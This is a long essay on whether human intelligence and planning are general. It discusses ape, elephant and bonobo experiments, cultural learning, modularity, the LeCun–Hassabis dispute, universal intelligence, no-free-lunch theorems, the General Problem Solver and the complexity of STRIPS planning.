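An independent study tested whether apes leave one exit uncovered because they find it awkward to use both hands. Chimpanzees covered both exits of parallel tubes in 24.4% of trials when researchers dropped two rewards at once, but in 3.4% when a single reward could fall from either tube. Awkwardness can't explain this difference, though it may explain why even the first figure is low.

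Jan Engelmann and colleagues used a different task, in which chimpanzees could steady two platforms of food against a falling stone. The apes steadied both in 72% of trials when the stone might hit either platform, but also in 49% of trials when it could hit only one. Redshaw and Suddendorf argue that the apes may just have wanted both pieces of food, and paid more attention to both when a tube pointed at each. In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* (2024), Engelmann, Völter and colleagues agree that there is no simple test for whether animals that cannot speak consider alternative possibilities.

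Newer results make the difference between humans and apes less clear. In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) tested 12 elephants with a forked tube. An elephant could cover both exits by scooping its trunk under them, but only one, Nammei, did so with any regularity. She started after 205 trials and covered both exits in 89 of her next 192 solo trials, so she probably learned by trial and error. Hope and colleagues also report unpublished results from 21 chimpanzees. Four covered both exits on their first trial, and three did so 18 times in a row. If these results hold up, some chimpanzees can pass the test as four-year-olds do.

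None of these animals had to combine knowledge of several unrelated subjects in a new plan, so the experiments give no reason to doubt that humans are better at cross-domain planning. They also do not show why humans are better at it.

### Learning from others

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether humans do better than apes on mental tasks of every kind, as they should if they simply have more general intelligence. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following another's gaze, the children averaged about 74% and the apes 33–36%.

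Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special talent for learning from others, which gives them access to everything their group knows. The result is hard to reconcile with a general advantage that is present from the start. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the tasks did not test long plans and the children were young. Two-year-olds also behave like apes with the forked tube, but children usually improve between the ages of three and five. This improvement could come from a maturing brain or from years of learning from adults, and a comparison at two and a half cannot show which. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, found that ravens, unlike the children, were similar to apes on both physical and social tasks.

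Apes do learn from each other, and a recent experiment shows how much this can matter. Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues (2026), in *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, gave two groups of sanctuary bonobos a log with food in its holes. Nobody had ever seen these bonobos use sticks to extract food. On the fourth day a female called Salonga did so, and by that evening eleven members of her group had done the same, compared with two in the other group.

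Over the whole experiment, 28 of the 48 bonobos arrived at least once already carrying a tool or something to make one from. Zanutto and colleagues count this as planning, and it may be, but Lind's learner would also pick up the habit if bringing sticks to the log was regularly rewarded. The groups differed whichever explanation is right. The second group caught up later, when the researchers supplied sticks, so its members had been capable of the skill all along.

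### What the explorers didn't know

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich attribute human success mainly to social learning. In *The Cultural Niche* (2011) they argue that no individual is clever enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat. People copy what others do, often without knowing why it works, and small improvements accumulate over generations. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) supports this with the fates of stranded explorers.

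In 1860 Robert Burke led an expedition from Melbourne to cross Australia, with William Wills as one of his officers. They had camels, ample stores and an inland depot at Cooper Creek. Burke, Wills and two companions nearly reached the north coast. One companion died on the way back, and the other three men got to the depot in April 1861, hours after the men stationed there had given up and left. They soon ran short of food, though the Yandruwandha people lived well there. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour, and the men later gathered and ground nardoo themselves. Wills wrote in his journal that he relished it, but he kept getting weaker. He and Burke were dead by early July. The third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

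Badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and this probably contributed to the deaths. The Yandruwandha processed the plant in a way that made it much safer, without any theory of vitamins, which scientists discovered only decades later. Nobody could have predicted the danger from the look or taste of a nardoo cake. Burke and Wills had planned on a grand scale, but they died partly because their last plan wrongly assumed that filling their stomachs would nourish them.

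This is good evidence that a human brain is not enough by itself, but it's a harsh test of what a brain can do. The men were already exhausted, and they had about ten weeks to solve a problem that the Yandruwandha's ancestors may have taken generations to solve. Stories about explorers who coped are also less memorable. Roald Amundsen's is an exception. From 1903 he spent two winters on King William Island in the Arctic, near where the 129 men of John Franklin's expedition had died half a century earlier. The Netsilik people taught him about fur clothing and dog sleds, and he used both to reach the South Pole in 1911. Amundsen depended on culture as much as Boyd and colleagues would expect. But he also sought out this knowledge because he expected to need it on later journeys, which is a good example of planning.

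In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex and colleagues (2019) tested in a laboratory whether people can improve a technology without understanding it. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track faster by sliding four weights along its spokes. Moving the weights towards the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them off balance can give it a better start. Each person had five tries and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but when asked which of two wheels would roll faster, people at the end of a chain did no better than people at the beginning. In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. This did not improve understanding overall, and it tended to make the next person focus on one of the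 two principles and neglect the other.

The experiment shows that people can inherit and improve a device they don't understand. This is easier with the wheel because it has only four movable parts and gives a result within seconds. A Mars probe has thousands of parts, each flight takes months, and most random changes would ruin the probe, so engineers have to predict the effects of a design before they build it.

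### Pinker's cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. Plants and animals protect themselves with shells, poisons and speed, which take many generations to evolve. A person who understands a little about causes can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, too quickly for the prey to evolve a defence. People can also share such knowledge without losing it. Pinker therefore thinks that causal reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more useful.

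He also suggests how brains that evolved for foraging could do science. People reuse ideas about space, force and objects for abstract subjects, as when they say prices rise or an argument has weight. By combining these ideas, they can reason about things none of their ancestors encountered. On this account, the engineer's versatility comes from a limited stock of concepts that people can apply almost anywhere.

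Both sides accept that people reason and learn from each other, but they disagree about where most new knowledge comes from. Nardoo supports the view of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, since the benefit of preparing it properly is invisible and delayed. Hunting supports Pinker's view, because a tracker has to infer from fresh prints where an animal went, and inherited knowledge cannot supply that answer. The premise that one general planning ability explains human achievement is therefore too simple. Planners need inherited knowledge to make their forecasts, but copying alone cannot produce a long new plan that has to work the first time. The argument for general machines takes the ability to make such plans as its model.

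### Modules or a general mechanism

Evolutionary psychologists disagree about whether an individual mind contains a general planning mechanism. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found the field, argue that the mind consists mostly of modules, which are specialised mechanisms for recurring problems such as choosing a mate or detecting a cheat. A module responds to one kind of input quickly and automatically, using its own store of information. Cosmides and Tooby doubt that a general mechanism could compete with specialised ones, because "jacks of all trades are masters of none".

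They also argue that a mind with only general mechanisms would have no way to tell which of endlessly many problems to work on, or when it had solved one. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept this argument against a completely blank mind, but reply that inborn motives can supply the goals. Hunger, for example, gives a child the goal of getting food, which the child can reach by crying, copying someone, stumbling on a solution or making a plan. Evolution could thus specify the goal and leave the means to general learning and reasoning. Chiappe and MacDonald think the unstable climates in which humans evolved favoured this arrangement, because solutions suited to one habitat kept going out of date.

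They find signs of it in ravens too. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens got it by repeatedly pulling up the string with the beak and holding the slack with a foot. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new, and Heinrich reports that it appeared suddenly rather than through gradual trial and error.

Cosmides and Tooby call people's ability to improvise "improvisational intelligence" and regard its origin as an enigma. Natural selection can only shape a mechanism for conditions that recur over many generations, and a truly new problem has not occurred before. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, replies that new problems are new only in their details. Similarity, co-occurrence, and cause and effect are present in every habitat and generation. Selection could therefore produce mechanisms specialised for these abstract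 relations, which would work on problems that nobody had met before.

Koenigshofer's proposal removes much of the disagreement. A mechanism specialised for cause and effect counts as a module because of how it evolved, but it has a general use because planners need to reason about cause and effect in every domain. The proposal also gives the hypothesis of shared subproblems a possible origin. But it concerns what natural selection could have produced, and doesn't establish how much of human thinking relies on such mechanisms rather than narrower ones.

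### From one mind to one machine

The definition and possibility claims hold on any of these views, but the cultural view changes what humans are evidence for. Burke and Wills had complete human brains but could not feed themselves at Cooper Creek. A large population with knowledge inherited over many generations put probes on Mars. A machine that matched one brain but had no access to that knowledge would be in the same position as the stranded explorers. It would have to learn from human records or other machines and, where the records ran out, run its own trials, some of which would take years however fast it thought.

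The views of Pinker and of Chiappe and MacDonald give more support to the forecast claim, because both trace much of human versatility to mechanisms that work in many domains. Koenigshofer's view also supports it, because developers who train a machine on varied problems would repeatedly expose it to the same abstract relations. But these views support only the half of the forecast about planning. In Chiappe and MacDonald's account, people's preferences come from hunger and other motives that evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A machine that acquired the general mechanisms would not automatically acquire anything like those motives.

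If Cosmides and Tooby are right that most of the mind is modular, a human mind is more like a large collection of machines, and the forecast loses this support. The human example would also be misleading, because people would seem general mainly to themselves, having built a world full of problems that suit the modules they happen to have.

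## Magnus Carlsen at chess: whether human intelligence is general at all

Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player of all time, but he would lose to a program on an ordinary computer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess. It argues that human intelligence as a whole is similar, and that people are specialists who seem general only to themselves. If so, the definition claim is weaker, because it uses human planning as its example of generality.

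According to Goldfeder and colleagues, people call humans general for two reasons. An educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as walking, thinking abstractly and making complex plans, and humans can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both reasons are circular, because they define generality by what humans can do. Evolution made people good at learning what mattered for survival, and people rarely notice what they can't learn. One of their examples is echolocation. Some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues, but none could catch moths that way.

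Chess is a poor example of human intelligence not being general. Nobody's ancestors survived by playing it, yet most children can learn the rules. Carlsen's losses to computers show that they play better than he does, not that he can learn only a few things. A program that only plays chess can't learn draughts. Goldfeder and colleagues also remark that writing a program to beat Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. But humans write those programs, so people can achieve superhuman chess by building a machine for it.

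### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and co-author of the paper, had already made the argument in public. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the dispute that followed in December 2025. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is "simply an illusion". He said "We suck" at chess, because people don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

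Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On the Carlsen example, Hassabis found it amazing that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

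The 747 is a better example than chess. People designed chess for people to play, so it was bound to suit human minds. An aircraft has to fly under physical laws that nobody designed, whether or not aerodynamics comes naturally to humans.

LeCun also said on the podcast that intelligence is about predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. So his idea of intelligence is close to the one behind the definition claim, but he rejects the word "general".

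### The formula for universal intelligence

"Universal intelligence" is Legg and Hutter's name for the quantity that their formula measures. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.) In symbols, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
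- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The computer that runs these programs is the reference machine.

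Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there are only three environments. The first two are games that Legg and Hutter describe. In the first, the player has two actions and earns 2^(−k) in round k for choosing a different action from the one before. A player who always switches earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, or 1/2 in total. In the second, the player starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there in round k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing in round k earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns 2^(−k−1). Resting forever earns 1/16 in total, and climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3. The third environment is chess, where perfect play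 earns 1. Let the complexities of the three environments be 4, 5 and 20 bits, figures chosen only to keep the sums easy.

Three agents play the switching game and the slide. A chess program repeats one action in the switching game and stays at the bottom of the slide. A short-sighted learner has learned that switching is rewarded, but it never climbs the slide because it considers only the next reward. A planner looks two rounds ahead. The table leaves out what the short-sighted learner and the planner would lose while learning.

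| Environment | Weight | Chess program | Short-sighted learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.002** | **0.033** | **0.042** |

The planner ranks first because it gives up a small reward now for a larger one later. Playing perfect chess adds only about a millionth to the chess program's score. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue would score very low.

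The full measure also depends mostly on simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), performance on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determines almost the entire score, even though almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, probably too few to state the rules of chess, so Carlsen's weakness at chess would hardly affect his universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well even so, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human sense organs.

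### The choice of reference machine

Complexity depends on the reference machine, because a description that is long in one programming language may be short in another. A new language could describe chess with the single digit 0, and everything else with a 1 followed by its old description. Chess would then take one bit, and each of the other two games would take one bit more than before. The chess program's score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.5, while the planner's would fall by half to 0.021.

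Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine can change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without this restriction, any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once the agent behaves in any other way. AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, scores lowest on some others.

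Leike and Hutter consider these reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Bennett takes their result as a reason to stop measuring the intelligence of software apart from its body and surroundings.

This is also a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues. A chess match objectively tests who plays better chess, but they need an equally objective test of breadth to show that humans are narrow. Any such test must weight some tasks more than others, and mathematics alone does not determine the weights.

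### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a truly general intelligence is not feasible, because no single method works best for every problem. They base this on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

The theorem concerns searches among a finite number of options, each with one of a finite number of possible values. A problem is any assignment of values to options. If two search methods never try the same option twice and both get the same number of tries, then under any way of grading the values they find, each grade occurs in the same number of problems for both methods. So if every problem is equally likely, all such methods have the same average performance.

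For example, suppose a prospector has four plots of land arranged in a square. Each plot either contains gold or doesn't, so there are 16 possible maps. The prospector has time to dig two plots and starts with the top left. If it is empty, one method is to dig next door in the top right, and another is to dig in the opposite corner.

| Possible maps | Number of maps | Next door finds gold | Opposite corner finds gold |
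|---|---|---|---|
| All maps | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Exactly two plots with gold | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Two neighbouring plots with gold | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Two diagonal plots with gold | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first dig finds gold in eight of the 16 maps. In the other eight, each remaining plot has gold in four, so it doesn't matter which one the prospector digs next. But suppose the prospector knows that gold here always lies in a vein under two neighbouring plots. If the top left is empty, both remaining possibilities include the opposite corner, so digging there always succeeds. If the gold always lay under two diagonally opposite plots instead, it would be better to dig a plot beside the top left.

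Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, every method does equally well if and only if shuffling the options always turns a problem in the set into a problem in the set. The six maps with two gold plots meet this condition. The four maps with a vein don't, because swapping two plots can turn neighbouring gold plots into a diagonal pair. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of these maps meet it, and the proportion shrinks quickly as the number of options grows. Sets of realistic problems usually fail to meet it too, because nearby options tend to have similar values.

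In a world where every problem was equally likely, every method would need about 500,000 tries on average to find the one good option in a million. Planning would be useless, because past events would not help anyone forecast what came next. People forecast many things successfully, so they do not live in such a world.

The theorem therefore rules out a method that is better than the others on average over all possible problems, but not one that does well at most of the problems that occur in a world with regularities. Legg and Hutter gave a similar answer years earlier, noting that their measure of intelligence does not weight all environments equally. Their measure is also a scale, so one agent can score higher than another without doing well in every environment.

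Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems give no reason to treat all problems as equally likely. But he warns that assuming some problems are more likely than others doesn't show which method to use. The prospector can't choose a method just by knowing that gold follows some pattern, because a pattern of neighbours requires a different method from a pattern of diagonals. Similarly, to explain human breadth, we need to explain why brains suit so many subjects. One possible explanation is Koenigshofer's proposal that brains evolved to handle similarity, co-occurrence, and cause and effect, since these relations occur almost everywhere.

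Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each one gets almost nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. But tasks can share skills, and the argument would be decisive only if they didn't. Someone who has learned arithmetic, for example, doesn't have to learn it again for shopping, carpentry and navigation. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. How much performance a system loses by being general thus depends on how much its tasks have in common, which is also the question in the argument from human dam-builders.

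### Unlimited time and finite brains

Hassabis's theoretical argument relies on Turing machines, idealised computers that follow simple rules and have unlimited memory. A suitable Turing machine can carry out any computation. So can a patient person with instructions and unlimited paper and time, which means Carlsen could play perfect chess by this method.

But this standard is too easy to meet. The chip in a washing machine could also run any program if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks it can learn medicine, because following instructions is much easier than working out what they should be. Hassabis made the stronger claim that brains could *learn* anything computable. With unlimited time, though, even a very poor learner could try every possible program until one fitted the data. His standard therefore cannot explain what makes people more general than a simple computer.

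Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but their main reply is that it wouldn't matter if they were, because real people have finite memory, time and attention and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a panel of 20 lights has about a million patterns, so an arbitrary rule that answers yes or no to each pattern takes about a million bits to write down. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, mentions that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi, which is about a third as much information. With 40 lights, a rule would take about a trillion bits.

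This standard is too hard to meet. A computer could store the rule for 40 lights, but no computer that anyone could build could store one for 400. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to memorise it. Every physical machine can handle only a negligible fraction of them, so by this standard no machine is noticeably more general than Carlsen or a washing machine.

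A useful standard of generality has to allow for finite brains and count only real-world subjects. By that standard, people are far more general than chimpanzees, which also have finite brains and blind spots but have never learned chemistry or bookkeeping. This difference matters even though neither species can learn everything.

### Tasks that no human can learn

Yampolskiy uses a stricter standard. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so a single counterexample is enough to show that humans don't qualify. He lists several tasks that AI systems could already do in 2020, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He restricts the claim to people without computers, and suggests proving that a task is beyond them by showing that learning it at human speed would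 take longer than 120 years.

His most interesting example is a thought experiment by LeCun. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and neighbouring fibres mostly carry signals from neighbouring points in the visual field. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that permanently scrambled the order of the fibres. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people.

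If he is right, the visual system, like the prospector who looks for veins, works well because it assumes that neighbours are related, and it fails when the nerve fibres are shuffled. That makes it specialised, but an adult may still be able to solve the problem by other means. An engineer who recorded the signals could look for fibres that tend to be active together, infer that they were neighbours, and program a computer to restore the original order. People would then have found a way to do the task without their visual cortex learning it, much as they built machines to fly and to play chess.

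Machines can't fill every gap in this way, because people have to notice a problem before they can build something to solve it. LeCun's point about blind spots is strongest here. There may be regularities that no human has ever suspected, and a list of human achievements can't show how many.

Yampolskiy's definition implies both that humans are not general and that artificial general intelligence would be the same as superintelligence. From this equivalence he concludes that the debate about how quickly one would lead to the other is settled in favour of a sudden jump. But a definition can't settle that debate, because engineers could still build a machine with human breadth years before one that could learn everything, whatever they called the first machine.

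### When a specialist is the better investment

Stuart Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) also starts from the premise that humans are "very far from being general intelligences". Armstrong argues that people would be hopeless at predicting how a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would behave. One reader replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict this. Armstrong also asks a more important question, whether a generalist is a good way to get things done.

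The researcher Wei Dai objected by asking why, if specialists are better, evolution didn't produce a separate species for every kind of work that people do. Humans can become chemical engineers or programmers, and no animal had already evolved an instinct for either job. Armstrong replied that this might only show that a little understanding and planning can accomplish a lot.

Armstrong then added a simple model. Suppose intelligence has three parts, social, spatial and scientific, each with a score from 0 to 100, and that an agent's power is the three scores multiplied together. This favours balance, since a zero anywhere reduces the power to zero. But suppose that developers could build any of three systems with the same effort:

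- (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000
- (20, 20, 5), with a power of 2,000
- (100, 5, 5), with a power of 2,500

They should build the last one, even though the formula rewards generality. Armstrong also considers that different systems might combine badly. If joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) gave only (21, 21, 5), the pair would have a power of 2,205, less than either system alone.

Armstrong invented all these numbers, so the model shows only that the result depends on cost. If the balanced system had been (15, 15, 15), its power would have been 3,375 and developers should have chosen it. Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible and the most worrying kind. The model is a problem for the forecast claim rather than the possibility claim.

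### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. This is an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They don't define "useful", and say their argument doesn't depend on the exact definition.

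Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. But one system could do both by sending each job to a different specialised part, and they accept that such a system might match the specialists. They also recommend world models, internal simulations that predict the effects of a system's actions, because these make planning possible.

Despite its name, this goal requires more breadth than human-level AI does. An AI that could learn every human task and others would be general in the ordinary sense, but Goldfeder and colleagues refuse to call it general because its range would still be limited. They argue that this is more than semantics, because a misleading name can misdirect a whole field, for instance towards imitating people. That is a good reason not to treat human abilities as an upper limit, but we can still use them as an example.

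### Generality as a matter of degree

The definition claim makes sense even if people can learn only a small part of what is possible. But it can't provide a single ranking of every possible mind, because the ranking depends on how tasks are weighted.

Some comparisons don't require weights. Bennett counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This rule does not rank people above bats, because a human can't do everything a bat can. If the rule covers only the domains that people can learn, a machine that could learn all of them and plan through them would be at least as general as a person. A machine that couldn't learn some of these domains but could learn many others would be harder to classify.

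Planning partly shows which gaps matter, because many chains of causes involve the same few domains. A planner would seldom need echolocation, so being unable to learn it would matter little. If it could never learn how people behave, it could still choose good chess moves, but its plan to get milk would become unreliable at the prize-giving, the car-hire desk and the supermarket till.

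## The General Problem Solver: whether human planning can be mechanised

In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began to build the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to solve many kinds of problem in the way people do. If it had worked as they hoped, it would have settled the possibility claim, because a machine would have been planning by human methods.

Newell and Simon's previous program, the Logic Theorist, had produced its first proof in August 1956, but it could only prove theorems in one branch of logic. They compared it with recordings of people talking aloud while they worked on logic problems. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) report in *In Pursuit of Mind*, a review of Newell's research, that people were more goal-directed than the program and chose each step by how much closer it would bring them to the goal.

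Newell and Simon analysed the transcripts step by step. In one puzzle, each letter of DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a different digit, and D is 5. One person worked out that T must be 0, because 5 + 5 = 10. The same person then tried R = 7 and inferred that L would be 3 and that G would be 1 or 2. But L is 8, since the solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970. Newell and Simon recorded such mistakes too, because they wanted a program whose steps they could compare with a person's.

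### Means-ends analysis

The method they found in the transcripts, and gave to GPS, is means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and list the differences.
2. Take the most important difference and choose an action that reduces it.
3. If the action is possible now, carry it out and return to the first step.
4. If it isn't possible, make whatever is missing a new goal and apply the same method to that.

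Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to be in Menlo Park, California. The biggest difference between the traveller's location and the goal is more than 2,000 miles, and flying reduces it. But the traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become new goals. People use the same backward chaining to plan a trip for milk.

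The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the method. Three disks, small, medium and large, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. Suppose the program treats the position of the largest misplaced disk as the most important difference. Its first goal is then to move the large disk to C, but the medium disk is in the way, and the medium disk can't move because the small one is on top of it.

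| Move | Reason |
|---|---|
| Small disk to C | Frees the medium disk |
| Medium disk to B | Frees the large disk |
| Small disk to B | Clears peg C |
| Large disk to C | Removes the biggest difference |
| Small disk to A | Frees the medium disk |
| Medium disk to C | Removes the next difference |
| Small disk to C | Removes the last difference |

This solution is the shortest possible, but the program finds it only because a person specified that large disks matter most. If the program dealt with the smaller disks first, it would pile the small and medium disks on peg C and then have to move both away to make room for the large one.

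### Eleven tasks

In *GPS* (1969), George Ernst and Newell tested the program on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, a river-crossing puzzle, measuring water with jugs, symbolic integration, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. The tasks have little in common on the surface, but the same procedure worked on all of them. Laird and Rosenbloom quote Newell's remark that GPS was the first program with "pretensions to generality", because it kept its problem-solving method separate from the description of any particular task.

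A programmer had to write those descriptions for each task, specifying the possible situations, the available actions, the differences that mattered, their order of importance, and which actions reduced which differences. For the trip to California, the programmer would have had to decide that the traveller's location, money and tickets were relevant and the colour of the suitcase was not. Much of the difficulty of a new problem lies in such decisions, which people made on GPS's behalf.

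The format of the descriptions also caused trouble. Ernst and Newell had discussed it in an earlier paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). A format has to be flexible enough to express many tasks, but rigid enough that one set of methods can work on all of them. These requirements conflict, and making GPS more general did not make it better at hard problems.

One of the eleven tasks was the Königsberg bridge puzzle, which asks for a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. No such walk exists. Each time a walker passes through a district, they use two of its bridges, one to enter and one to leave, so only the districts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four districts of Königsberg had an odd number. GPS could search for a route, but it had no way to find this proof that none exists.

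GPS failed on larger problems because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly. If five actions are possible at every step, there are about ten million sequences of ten steps and nearly a hundred trillion of twenty. Means-ends analysis avoids most of them when the programmer has supplied a good order of differences, as in the Tower of Hanoi. When nobody knows a good order, the program has to try alternatives, and 1960s computers had little memory to keep track of them. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, parts of GPS also worked on their own subgoals without taking the wider problem into account, which led them deeper into dead ends.

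People were more flexible than GPS even on the puzzles it could solve. Someone might work out a whole route to California without thinking about tickets, and fill in the details later. Newell and Simon built a second version, Planning GPS, that first solved a simplified problem and used the solution as a guide. Neither it nor its early successors could switch back and forth between outline and detail as people did. Newell spent much of his career on such limitations. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) follows this work through to Soar, the more general system he worked on in his last decade.

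GPS therefore mechanised the part of human planning that searches for steps once somebody has defined the problem, but not the defining itself. Simon and Newell had predicted in 1958 that, in a "visible future", machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, quotes this prediction and argues that people still do most of the work. They choose a language model's training data, network structure and training task, and often word the question carefully too. On Roitblat's list, the machine's only contribution is to adjust its parameters during training.

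But people make most of these choices once, before the system is given a particular problem, whereas GPS needed a new description for every task. People don't choose the structure of their own brains, so a system doesn't need to choose its own design to be comparable to them. It matters more whether a finished system can define an unfamiliar problem for itself. In late 2026, systems scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, which requires them to discover the objective, so machines can now do this, at least in small environments.

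### How hard planning is in the worst case

GPS might have failed on larger problems because it was a poor program, or because planning is hard for any program. Computer scientists can separate these explanations by asking how much harder a problem becomes as it gets larger, whatever the method.

Many of their results concern the language of STRIPS, a planning system from 1971 that adopted GPS's approach. A situation in STRIPS is a list of statements, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and postconditions, the statements it makes true or false. For example, a robot can move block C from block A to the table only if nothing is on top of C. Afterwards, C is on the table and A has nothing on it.

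Even three blocks can cause difficulty for a planner that completes one part of the goal at a time. Suppose C is on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner might put C on the table and A on B, but then it must take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C, it leaves A under both other blocks. The right plan begins with a step towards the first part of the goal (C to the table), completes the second (B on C), and then returns to the first (A on B).

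Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any solution is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can always decide using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the task. It also means that a fast method for planning would give a fast method for every other problem that a program can solve within such a memory limit.

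The first half is surprising because a plan can be very long. Moving a tower of 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A program can find out whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. To look for a plan of up to 1,024 steps, it can pick a possible halfway situation and check whether 512 steps are enough to reach it and another 512 to get from there to the goal. It checks each half in the same way. After ten halvings only single steps remain, so the program has to remember only about ten halfway situations at once. This saves memory but takes more time, because the program may have to try every possible situation as the halfway point, and a task described by 300 true-or-false statements has more possible situations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

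For the second half, Bylander showed how to turn a computation into a planning task. The statements describe what is in the computer's memory, and the actions imitate its operations, so a plan exists exactly when the computation succeeds. Computer scientists think some of these computations take exponentially long by any method, although Bylander noted that nobody had proved it.

Simplifying the actions hardly makes planning easier. The problem stays as hard when no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) proves that this holds even with two preconditions and one postcondition, contrary to Bylander's conjecture. Bylander found a few easy cases, but only the one in which actions have no preconditions seemed easy for means-ends analysis. That case excludes actions such as flying to California, which requires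 a ticket and an airport.

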